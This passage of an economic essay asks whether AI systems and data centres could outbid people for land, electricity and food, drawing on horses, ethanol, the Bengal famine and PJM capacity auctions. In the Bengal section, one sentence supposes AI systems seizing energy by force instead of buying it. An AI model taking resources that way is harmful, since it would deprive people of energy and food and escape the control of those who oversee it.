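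That ceiling is much too high to keep food affordable. At a 5% return, an acre worth $4 million would rent for $200,000 a year. If it grew enough maize for 20 people, as a good acre can, each person would have to pay $10,000 a year for the land alone. But if satellites could be built and launched for a total of $1,000 per kilogram or less, going to orbit would cost about as much as building on Earth, and companies would have little reason to outbid farmers.

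### From electricity to food

The food that 8 billion people eat supplies about 0.8 trillion watts, or 4% of the energy humanity uses. Solar farms that produce as much per square kilometre as the Midwestern one could generate that much electricity on 80,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Austria. But farms and pastures take up about 48 million square kilometres, a third of the Earth's land. Crops turn well under 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, and most farmland feeds animals.

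People therefore need little energy but a lot of land, so they are at a greater disadvantage than in the earlier comparison of energy use. The maize from that acre feeds 20 people, whose bodies use 2 kilowatts in total, while panels on the same acre produce 40 kilowatts. If an acre of panels yields 20 times as much energy as an acre of maize, GLM 5.2, which did desk work on about a sixth of the energy in a worker's food, would need less than a hundredth as much land as the worker. If people and machines both had to rent land to produce their energy, the break-even point for a machine doing one person's job would rise from 440 watts to nearly 9,000.

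Solar companies already outbid farmers for individual fields. American developers commonly pay several hundred dollars an acre each year, and sometimes well over $1,000, for land that would rent for about $150 as cropland. This has hardly affected food prices, because the companies need so few fields. Solar farms covering about 2 million square kilometres, equal to 4% of farmland, could supply all the energy humanity uses now. Data centres can also be built where crops can't grow, since a cable or satellite link can carry their output from a desert to a city. Machines would seriously compete for good soil only once they had filled the best deserts, or if rules or a lack of power lines kept them out.

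Barnett thinks such competition could eventually make food too expensive for people to buy with their wages. Expensive energy can also raise food prices, even if no farmland is converted to other uses.

One way is through fertiliser. Factories make the ammonia for nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas, and about half of humanity depends on food grown with that fertiliser. When gas prices soared in Europe in 2022, many ammonia plants there cut production or shut down. Data centres that burn gas on site compete for the same fuel, though not yet on a scale that matters much. If 27 gigawatts of these on-site generators, the top of the IEA's range, ran constantly, they would burn between 1% and 2% of the gas the world uses.

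Farmers also need diesel for tractors and electricity for pumps. Irrigated fields make up about a fifth of cropland and grow around 40% of the world's food. Shulman suggests that cheap solar power could desalinate seawater and make the Sahara habitable. Growing a day's worth of wheat for one person takes roughly a cubic metre of water, and desalinating that much seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, more than the 2.4 kilowatt-hours in the wheat. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the water would cost 30 cents a day. At $1 it would cost $3, which is more than hundreds of millions of people now live on. Crops can also be made into biofuel, which lets drivers bid for the same grain as people who want to eat it.

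Technology could reduce the land needed to produce food. Some companies grow edible bacteria on hydrogen, which they make with electricity. If a fifth of the electricity's energy ended up in the food, feeding everyone this way would take about 4 trillion watts, a fifth of humanity's present energy use, and far less land than farming does. But each person would then need 500 watts of electricity for food, and would have to bid against the machines for it.

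Abundant energy would not be enough to let people live on their wages either. Shulman imagines an economy in which energy becomes 100 or 1,000 times more plentiful, while mental work becomes millions of times more plentiful. The price of a lawyer's hour relative to a piece of toast would then have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more. He mentions this to show how cheap legal advice would become, but it also means that the lawyer's work would buy far less food. If she earns $200 an hour and a slice of toast costs 15 cents, an hour's work now buys about 1,300 slices. After a ten-thousandfold fall, it would buy about an eighth of a slice.

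## Cases in which people or animals were priced out of a resource

People who fear that AI will outbid humans often point to horses, which engines replaced within a few decades. Closer parallels are cases in which poor people went hungry while grain was made into fuel or sold to buyers with more money. In each case it matters what was scarce, who outbid whom, and what rights the losers had.

### Working horses

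*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960, fewer than 3 million were left. A farm horse ate the harvest of about three acres a year. In 1915, feed for horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, took up 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 it took up 5 million, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

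Nobody outbid the horses for their feed, although this case looks like a contest for land. Tractors ran on fuel, and the land they freed increased the supply of crops, which made feed cheaper. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith also notes that calories became cheaper. He thinks urban land for stables and human time to look after the animals became scarce instead.

The figures support him on time more than on land. In 1910, more than 20 million American horses and mules lived on farms, where stable space was cheap, and only 3.45 million horses lived elsewhere. Farmers spent 792 million hours caring for their horses and mules in 1944, when they still had 12.6 million by the count in Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. That's about 63 hours a year for each animal, and a horse needs care even on days when it does no work. By 1944, tractors were saving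 940 million hours a year of field work and 760 million of animal care compared with 1917–21.

Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing the animals that died. Smith writes that people sent their horses to the glue factory, and some did, but in 1940 federally inspected slaughterhouses killed fewer than 19,000 horses and mules, or 6% of that year's decline in numbers. From 1948 to 1958, slaughter accounted for an average of about 40% of the decline.

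Breeders raised fewer colts when the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising a colt. After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in this ratio led to 7% to 9% fewer colts per horse. By 1931, breeders were producing about half of the 1.3 million colts a year that the country needed to keep the number of horses steady. A horse's work no longer paid for raising a new horse, which is close to human wages falling below subsistence.

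Early tractors were far from perfect substitutes for horses, although a common reply to the comparison with AI is that engines were nearly perfect substitutes, whereas AI will be much better at some human jobs than at others. Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, so many farmers kept both. Manufacturers then removed the horses' advantages one at a time, with a tractor for row crops in 1924 and rubber tyres for hauling in the 1930s. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. Being better at some tasks had delayed their replacement by two or three decades.

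Horses also lost value in places that had hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet the price of a horse there had halved since 1920, partly because northern farms and cities no longer needed theirs. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South. Workers could face the same problem if people who lose their jobs to AI all move into the occupations that remain.

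The largest difference between horses and people is that horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. If each farm horse had owned the three acres that fed it, it could have lived on the rent however little its work was worth. Instead, it ate only as long as its owner chose to feed it. America had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation, so their numbers had come to depend on what people would spend on a hobby.

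### Cars and people competing for grain

Between 2006 and 2008, the price of corn rose from about $2 a bushel to almost $8, and the prices of wheat, rice and soybeans rose by similar amounts. People in poor countries went hungry and rioted. Drought in Australia, growing demand in Asia and American ethanol production all contributed. The share of American corn that went into ethanol rose from 12.4% in the 2004/05 crop year to more than 38.5% in 2010/11, according to Abbott (2013), in *Biofuels, Binding Constraints and Agricultural Commodity Price Volatility*.

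*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2010) estimated how much of the price rise came from the US rule that fuel companies blend about 11 billion gallons of ethanol a year into petrol. The ethanol replaced roughly 8% of the country's petrol by volume. Making it used about 5% of the calories in the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, enough to feed around 350 million people.

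To turn that 5% into a price, Roberts and Schlenker needed to know how strongly farmers and buyers respond when food becomes more expensive. They used the weather to measure this, because comparing prices with harvests doesn't separate cause from effect. A high price leads farmers to plant more, but it can also result from farmers planting less, as happened with soybeans in 2004 when American growers feared a fungus. When bad weather reduces a harvest, the price rises without any change in what buyers want, so the fall in consumption shows how buyers respond to price. The bad harvest also runs down stocks, which raises the price that farmers expect for the next harvest, and the extra planting shows how farmers respond.

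Both responses were weak. When the price rose by 10%, farmers produced about 1% more and buyers consumed between 0.5% and 0.8% less. The price has to rise until the two responses together free up the 5% that the refiners take:

price rise = 0.05 / (*s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the elasticity of supply and *d* is the size of the elasticity of demand. With 0.11 for *s* and 0.06 for *d*, both within their range of estimates, the price rises by 29%, close to their own average of about 30%. Extra production supplied about 3.5 of the 5 percentage points, and lower consumption supplied the other 1.5.

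Refiners return up to a third of the calories as animal feed, which reduces the price rise to 20%. The published version, Roberts and Schlenker (2013), gives that figure with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 35%. Prices had roughly quadrupled, so ethanol caused only part of the spike. The 2010 version says other factors probably mattered more.

Other estimates vary widely. Carter, Rausser and Smith (2017), in *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies*, estimated that corn prices were about 30% higher from 2006 to 2014 than they would have been without the 2007 expansion of the ethanol mandate. They used stocks and futures prices to separate lasting changes in demand from temporary ones, which matter less because traders can meet them from storage. Their estimate of the long-run effect is similar, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 5% to 95%. Condon, Klemick and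 Wolverton (2013), in *Impacts of Ethanol Policy on Corn Prices*, reviewed earlier studies and found an average rise of 2% to 3% for each extra billion gallons of ethanol. For the 5.5 billion gallons that Carter and colleagues considered, that implies a rise of 11% to 17%.

The drivers could easily outbid the poor. In 2007, enough of these crops to give one person 2,000 calories a day cost about $74 a year wholesale. A 30% rise adds $22, which few American drivers would notice but is 6% of the income of someone living on a dollar a day. The law also helped the drivers by obliging companies to buy ethanol. Carter and colleagues assume that without the expanded mandate, ethanol production would still have reached 8.8 billion gallons in 2014, about two-thirds of the actual amount, which would mean that ordinary demand accounted for most of the fuel.

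### Did the price spike cause mass hunger?

At the time, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that a billion people were going hungry. The Journalist's Resource reports that FAO later reduced its figure for 2007–09 to 867 million. FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2012* (2012) calls the rise in hunger "less severe than previously estimated", although FAO's method measures habitual food intake and could miss a shortage lasting only a few months.

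Surveys also point to a smaller effect than people had feared. *The Impact of the Global Food Crisis on Self-Assessed Food Security* (Headey, 2013) used a Gallup poll that asked people about their own access to food. Across the countries in the sample, food security stayed the same or improved, apparently because incomes grew quickly and food prices rose little in some very populous countries, particularly India. *Was the global food crisis really a crisis?*, which used the same survey, estimates that 60 million to 250 million fewer people were short of food in 2008 than in 2005.

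But these totals don't show that expensive grain was harmless, because hunger might have fallen further without it. In the same survey data, food inflation is associated with more people going short of food. Some countries did much worse than the average. In 18 African countries, according to *Self-reported food insecurity in Africa during the food price crisis*, food security improved on average in rural households and worsened in urban ones. High prices help families that sell grain but hurt those that have to buy it.

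Governments also intervened. NDTV reported that UN agencies credited many of them with cushioning the shock and protecting the poorest. India restricted rice exports, which kept rice cheaper for Indians but raised its price in countries that had to import it. How people outbid by drivers fared therefore depended heavily on what they owned and where they lived.

### Bengal, 1943

The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine around this difference. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he defined a person's entitlement as all the combinations of goods that she can lawfully obtain, whether by growing food, working for a wage, selling what she owns, or receiving support from her family or the state. She starves when none of these combinations includes enough food. A failed harvest can cause this, but so can a lost job, a fall in wages, or a rise in the price of food, even if the country has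 as much food as before.

Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943. The official inquiry estimated that 1.5 million people died, but Sen thought the number was closer to 3 million. By his calculations, Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

The price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) to 37. If a labourer's daily pay had bought a kilogram of rice in December and hadn't changed since, it would have bought about 365 grams in August, or roughly 1,300 calories for the whole family.

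Japan had conquered neighbouring Burma, and Bengal was full of soldiers and military building sites, which the government paid for partly by printing money. This spending helped push up the price of rice. People with jobs in the war economy could still afford it, and in Calcutta the authorities and large employers also supplied many workers with rice at controlled prices. Farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen had no such protection, and they suffered most. Sharecroppers were also poor, but they received part of the harvest instead of cash, and far fewer of them became destitute.

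Critics think Sen underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the harvest statistics were too poor to support Sen's conclusion and that Bengal was short of food. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger argued that a fungal disease had destroyed much of the rice crop, which the official figures largely missed. A cyclone had also struck in October 1942, and imports of Burmese rice had stopped. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also thinks the shortage was real, and blames the British government for putting the war ahead of sending enough grain.

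If the critics are right, sharing out Bengal's own rice more evenly would have saved fewer people than Sen's figures suggest, and imports would have mattered more. But a shortage doesn't explain why labourers starved while clerks in Calcutta ate. Sen's theory explains who loses access to food, after a bad harvest as well as a good one, and he never claimed that every famine happens without a fall in supply.

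Other critics object to the theory itself. Alex de Waal, who studied famine in Sudan, pointed out that most famine victims die of disease, and that people sometimes go hungry by choice to save seed or livestock they will need later. Sen acknowledged that the theory doesn't cover food that soldiers or looters take by force, because entitlements concern what people can obtain lawfully. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover AI systems that seize energy instead of buying it.

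### Grain exports from British India

India exported grain during the famine of 1876–78, which killed at least 5 million Indians. The historian Mike Davis reports in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) that merchants shipped a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat to Europe in 1877–78, or about 325,000 tonnes. That was enough to give 1.5 million people 2,000 calories a day for a year. British buyers could pay more than Indian labourers who had lost their work to the drought, and the viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the trade.

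The railways that took grain to the ports could also bring it to districts where the rains had failed, so the exports alone don't show that trade made famines worse. In 2010 the economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared Indian districts before and after they got railways, and found that poor rains were much less likely to cause famine once a railway arrived. But a merchant sends grain to a hungry district only if somebody there can pay for it. Sen found that during Ethiopia's 1973 famine, some food left Wollo province while people there starved, because they were too poor to buy it.

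A British commission concluded in 1880 that drought caused famine largely by ending farm work, which left labourers without wages. Under the famine codes that followed, local officials were to offer paid work on public projects, so that people could buy food and merchants had a reason to bring it.

Smith uses India as a precedent for AI, noting that farmers there grew cash crops for distant buyers, which is thought to have worsened a famine in the late 1800s. His other example is the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes go short. He blames market forces in both cases, but on the Colorado legal rights matter more. Law in the western United States gives priority to whoever used the water first, and many farm districts have older rights than the cities do. Cities often pay much more for water than farmers earn by using it, and some pay farmers to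 leave fields unplanted. The farmers keep the water because they own the right to it, so the Colorado is a better example of property protecting a low bidder than of the market pricing people out.

### Famines and democracies

Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a fairly free press. He argued that newspapers in such a country report hunger early, and that a government that has to win elections has a strong reason to respond. Relief usually costs little compared with national income, because a famine rarely affects more than a small part of the population. When drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed as many as 5 million people on public works, and there was no mass starvation.

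Sen contrasted India with China, where between 15 million and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61. Local officials had exaggerated the harvests, there were no free newspapers to correct them, and the state took grain from the villages on the basis of the false figures. The peasants lost their food to the state, not to higher bidders, and they had no means of removing the government responsible.

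Critics dispute how strong the pattern is. They cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, though the death tolls were far smaller and are uncertain. Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, which would reduce famine whether or not elections did. India is the strongest evidence for Sen, because it was poor, had suffered famines under British rule, and hasn't had one on a comparable scale since independence.

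But elections have done much less to reduce ordinary hunger. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out in 1989 that India's death rate in normal years was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine. Unlike mass starvation, slow malnutrition rarely attracts reporters or brings down a government.

### How far the parallels with AI reach

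These cases show that people can lose access to food even when food is available and nobody wants to harm them. The grain figures also show that a new bidder needn't take much of the supply to cause this. As calculated in the previous section, solar farms on 4% of the world's farmland could supply as much energy as humanity uses now. If they displaced 4% of staple crops, Roberts and Schlenker's elasticities imply that grain prices would rise by about a quarter. That would be a serious burden for the poorest people, but far from enough to starve most of humanity. However, the elasticities come from fairly small changes, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if machines took half the land.

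In other ways AI could be a tougher competitor. Rich people can eat only so much, which limits the grain they buy for themselves. Cars raised that limit by giving drivers a use for far more grain than they could eat. An economy that keeps building machines may have no comparable limit on its demand for energy. Farmers also replaced about 70% of the grain that went into ethanol by producing more, which they couldn't do if all the good land were already in use.

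Relief would have to work differently too. Famines usually end with a better harvest, and public works can support people until then because their labour is still worth something. If AI permanently pushed wages below subsistence, people would need permanent support from property or transfers instead of work. That support would be easier to fund than relief was in Bengal, since an economy with that much machine labour would be very rich. Whether people could claim a share would depend on their rights, and if they became poorer slowly, voters and newspapers might react as weakly as they have to chronic hunger.

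## What data centres have done to electricity prices so far

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, so there is some evidence on whether the owners of AI systems can outbid people. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where the average household price rose from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2016 to nearly 20 cents in 2026, according to Penn State. Data centres caused part of that rise, but estimates of how much vary with the place, the year and the costs counted.

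### A small share of demand, in a few places

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of all electricity, and the IEA expects their share to be about 3% in 2030. In the United States, their share rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*, which summarises a literature review from Columbia University, gives a projection of 6.7% to 12% for 2028, or 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the planned sites companies will build.

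Prices depend on how quickly demand grows compared with supply, so even 12% could matter. American electricity use grew by only 6% between 2019 and 2025, but utilities, the companies that deliver power to homes, came to expect much more growth. In 2021 they forecast a need for 24 gigawatts of extra peak capacity, and in 2024 they forecast 166, about 90 of them for data centres. Many of the sites are in Northern Virginia, Texas and Ohio, where local lines and power plants have to serve them. As with ethanol and grain, a fairly small new demand can raise prices a lot when supply is slow to respond, and new power plants can take years to build.

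### How a capacity auction works

A grid operator has to match supply and demand at every moment, including on the hottest afternoon of the year. Some power plants run for only a few dozen hours a year, and their earnings may not cover the cost of staying open. Several American operators therefore also pay plants just to be available, at a rate called the capacity price, which is set by auction.

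The operator forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve in case plants break down. The usual standard is that shortages should force power cuts no more than about once in ten years. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* explains that the operator counts each plant at less than its full output, to allow for how it is likely to perform when the grid is under stress. Owners then choose the prices at which they offer capacity. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant the price of the highest accepted offer.

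Suppose one group of plants offers 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt per day, a second offers 30 at $50, and a third offers 20 at $200. If the operator needs 90 megawatts, the price is $50 and customers pay a total of $4,500 a day. If a new data centre raises the need to 95, the price rises to $200 and customers pay $19,000. Demand has grown by less than 6%, but the total cost has more than quadrupled. Most of the extra money goes to plants that would have been available anyway. Real auctions let the operator buy a little less when the price is high, so the jump is usually less abrupt.

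### Record prices at PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington DC and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its capacity price for the year from June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt-day. The price rose to $269.92 the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and has been higher since. PJM announced prices of $333.44 in December 2025 (PJM, 2025) and $325 in July 2026 (PJM, 2026).

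For example, a household that uses 8,900 kilowatt-hours a year, about what two average Americans use at home, draws about one kilowatt on average. We assume it draws two when demand on the grid peaks.

| Year starting in June | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Rough cost to the household per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $243 |
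| 2028 | $325.00 | $237 |
| 2028, without the price cap | $554.72 | $405 |

The last three auctions ended at a price cap, which PJM agreed with the governors of its states and the federal regulator. The agreement covers four auctions and also sets a minimum price, according to the American Public Power Association. Because of the cap, the small fall in price in July 2026 doesn't mean that supply had caught up with demand. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

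PJM also fell 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of its capacity requirement in the July auction. In the December auction, it had secured a reserve of only 14.4% against a target of 20%, which it blamed on surging data-centre demand and supply-chain delays. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but the July auction was for a year starting less than two years later, too soon for most new gas plants to be built. New Jersey's regulators say investors also hesitate because they can't tell how many data centres will be built and because PJM may change the auction rules.

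### How much of the capacity price is due to data centres

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centres in the forecast. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. He put their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. For the household in the table, 38% comes to about $90 a year.

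The cap lowers the July figure by limiting how far data centres can push up the price. Without the cap, at a price of $554.72, the same capacity would have cost about $28 billion. If the auction would have cost $10.1 billion without data centres, as the monitor's numbers imply, data centres would have accounted for nearly $18 billion of that total. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $9.9 billion in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive.

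Much of this cost comes from forecasts of data centres that haven't been built. The monitor found that these forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility Load Forecasts of Unbuilt Data Centers Costing Customers $47 Billion* (2026). The $47 billion in the title seems to be the total cost of the three auctions up to December 2025. The monitor attributed $23.1 billion of it to data centres, existing and forecast. Customers could therefore be paying higher prices because of data centres that will never be built.

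*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that this shows the auctions are at fault. If data centres inevitably raised household bills, similar growth would raise prices by similar amounts everywhere, and it doesn't. In regions that pay generators only for the electricity they deliver, a forecast alone costs customers nothing. This is a fair point about timing, but those regions also have to supply the data centres once they open, which can raise the price customers pay for energy.

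Even in PJM, energy contributed more than capacity to the rise in power costs in 2025. Utility Dive reports that wholesale power, which utilities and other suppliers buy to resell, cost $67 billion that year, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, and that energy made up 60% of the 2025 total. Based on the growth rates it gives, energy accounts for about $14 billion of the increase and capacity for about $8 billion. Data centres contributed to the higher energy costs, but so did the price of natural gas, which had been unusually low in 2024.

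### Who pays for new transmission

Data centres also need power lines and substations, and households help pay for these. In a study published in *Nature Energy*, researchers at Cornell University examined four large American grids from 2020 to 2025. They combined records of demand and infrastructure projects with data on 4,000 existing and planned data centres, then compared the costs each group of customers caused with the costs it was billed for.

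CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that spending across four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of the 2025 costs but paid about $3 billion, while households caused just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion.

This is because the formula that divides the costs uses past consumption. A data centre that hasn't opened has no past consumption, so the people already on the grid pay for most of the line that will serve it. Some of them live far away, such as the customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania who helped pay for upgrades that data centres in Virginia needed.

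The study is strong evidence that data centres don't cover their own costs, but their shortfall can explain less than half of what households overpaid. Data centres paid about $5.25 billion less than the costs they caused. Even if households covered all of that, about $7 billion of their overpayment had other causes. The shortfall is also modest per person, at about $36 each if the four grids are those of California, Texas, New York and PJM, which together serve roughly 145 million people.

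The Cornell team also estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas, but hardly at all in New York, which has fewer data centres. Costs rose most for rural and poorer customers, in some cases by 76% more than for people in cities. That figure is relative, so the difference could be a few dollars or a few hundred. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest increases linked to data centres, and people there reported some of the lowest use of generative AI.

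### Why more demand can lower prices

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines, poles and power plants and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each one to cover its costs. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. The data centre lowers other people's bills as long as serving it adds less than $200 million a year.

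This seems to have happened in much of the United States until recently. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) used a regression on 48 states to explain changes in average prices between 2019 and 2024. The states with the largest price increases typically had shrinking electricity sales, partly because customers with solar panels bought less from the grid, which spread its fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours.

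The study by Wiser and colleagues, most of whom work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is weaker evidence about data centres than it appears. It covers demand of every kind and has only 48 observations. It also uses the average price across all customers, which can fall even if nobody's bill changes. For example, if homes and shops buy 90 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents and a data centre then buys 10 at 8 cents, the average falls to 14.3 cents. The study period ends in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. Wiser and colleagues warn that the relationships may change and that some costs take years to reach customers.

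In a working paper, Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine examined 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them, and estimated what household and industrial electricity prices would have been without the data centres added between 2020 and 2025. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports that those data centres raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase, and industrial prices by 0.54 cents, about 15% of the total increase. Sites that rent space to other businesses had a clear effect on prices, but those of the largest technology companies did not. Household prices also rose less where utilities had already been using more of their existing equipment, which is surprising if spare capacity keeps bills down. Those utilities may have had more experience with large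 customers.

The consulting firm Brattle and the Energy Systems Integration Group modelled the effect of one very large new customer in four American electricity markets. They found that the same customer could cut everyone else's rates by about 6% or raise them by about 9%, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The effect depends mostly on whether the grid has spare capacity, whether the customer uses as much power as it promised, and how much the rules require it to pay.

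### Storms, fires and old equipment

Most of the rise in American electricity bills has causes other than data centres. According to Utility Dive's report on Berkeley Lab's July 2026 update, household rates have risen by 33% since 2019, but the average rate for all customers is only 3% higher than in 2019 after inflation. Nearly all of that 3% came between 2024 and 2025, when real rates rose by 2.6%. This is consistent with data centres having recently begun to affect prices more, but also with the recovery in gas prices.

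California had by far the largest increase in electricity prices between 2019 and 2024, at 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wiser and colleagues attribute most of it to wildfires, including the cost of preventing and insuring against them. Hurricanes and other storms raised prices elsewhere. The jump in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine also raised electricity prices, because gas produces about 43% of American electricity. Utilities are also replacing old equipment. About 70% of transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old, and spending on local distribution reached $50.9 billion in 2023, up 160% in 20 years.

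*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, the review from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, concludes that these costs matter more to prices than data centres do. Google, which builds data centres, helped fund the review through its charitable arm, but Berkeley Lab's figures support the same conclusion. Data centres also add a new cost to bills that many people already can't pay. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) cites a finding that about one in six American households was behind on its utility bills before the war in Iran raised energy prices.

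### Estimates for the next few years

Models of the years to 2030 mostly predict larger effects than data centres have had so far. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts. In a representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68% of the increase due to higher wholesale prices and the rest to transmission charges. Texas has no capacity auction, so ITIF is wrong if it means that capacity auctions are the whole problem.

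In the model, building new gas plants near the data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents, and the increase rose to 1.87 cents if data centres paid no share of transmission costs. All these figures assume that companies build every announced project, which is unlikely.

| Estimate | Source | Change in cents per kilowatt-hour | Change per year for the household using 8,900 kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
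| 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Market Business News | 0.17 | $15 |
| PJM, capacity only, from June 2028 | Utility Dive | about 1.0 | $90 |
| Texas, with all announced projects | Zhou and colleagues | 0.92 to 1.87 | $82 to $166 |
| One very large customer, modelled | Volts | −1.2 to 1.8 | −$107 to $160 |

HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports a study in which wholesale electricity prices rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if nobody builds new power plants, while losses outside the data-centre sector stay below 0.1% of GDP. But households can lose more than the fall in GDP. When a family pays its power company $100 more for the same electricity, the company's owners gain about what the family loses, so the total barely changes.

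### What data centres could pay

Rental prices for chips show that their owners could bid much more for electricity. At its March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, an H100 chip brings in $1.68 for each kilowatt-hour it uses, more than eight times what an American household pays per kilowatt-hour. H100s using a gigawatt of power would bring in about $14.7 billion if rented out all year.

An owner who still has to recover the cost of the hardware could spend about 80 cents of that on electricity, as calculated earlier. Once she has paid for the chips, running them is better than leaving them idle at almost any electricity price below $1.68. Data centre owners could therefore bid about twice as much in a sudden shortage as they could in the long run.

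Capacity prices matter even less to data centres, and a price high enough to make families turn off their air conditioning would hardly affect them. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for one megawatt costs about $119,000 a year, less than 1% of the $14.7 million that a megawatt of rented H100s could earn. For the household in the earlier table, capacity makes up about 13% of a $1,780 bill.

These numbers support the premise that AI's owners can outbid people, with two reservations. First, chip rents reflect what AI companies are willing to pay, and some of that money comes from investors who hope for profits later. If those investors stopped funding them, rents would fall, and so would bids for power. Second, the 20 cents that households pay is the market price, not the most they would pay. A family may be willing to pay $2 for the kilowatt-hour that runs its fridge and lights, so data centres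 would first outbid it for heating and cooling, which use much more electricity.

Data centres now pay far less than their limit of 80 cents, because generators will sell to them at that lower price. They still raise prices for others, because meeting their demand requires running more expensive plants and building new lines.

### What higher prices would take from a poor household

Suppose two Americans live on $20,000 a year and use the same 8,900 kilowatt-hours. A family of five in a low-income country lives on $1,825 a year ($5 a day in total) and uses 360 kilowatt-hours, enough for lights, phones, a fan and perhaps a television. Both households initially pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table shows what they would spend if they didn't cut their use.

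| Price per kilowatt-hour | American household | Share of income | Family in a low-income country | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $1,780 | 9% | $72 | 4% |
| 60 cents | $5,340 | 27% | $216 | 12% |
| $1.68 | $14,950 | 75% | $605 | 33% |

At 60 cents, the Americans could still buy food. If it costs them about $6,500 a year, they would have around $8,000 left for rent and everything else. But they would use less electricity and fall behind on the rent or have their power cut off, and some people would die in heatwaves and cold spells. At $1.68, they would have to give up nearly everything electric except the fridge and a few lights.

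Current prices are far below these levels. The rise in PJM's capacity price from $28.92 to $333.44 added about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the household in the earlier table, and data centres caused only part of that. Going from 20 cents to 60 would take an increase of 40 cents. Wholesale power makes up only part of a retail bill. If it accounts for 10 of the 20 cents, its price would have to rise fivefold for the retail price to triple.

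The family in the low-income country loses a smaller share of its income because it uses little electricity. Many such families have no electricity connection. Food prices affect these families far more. If this family spends 60% of its income on food, a 20% rise in food prices costs it $219 a year, while tripling the price of electricity costs it $144.

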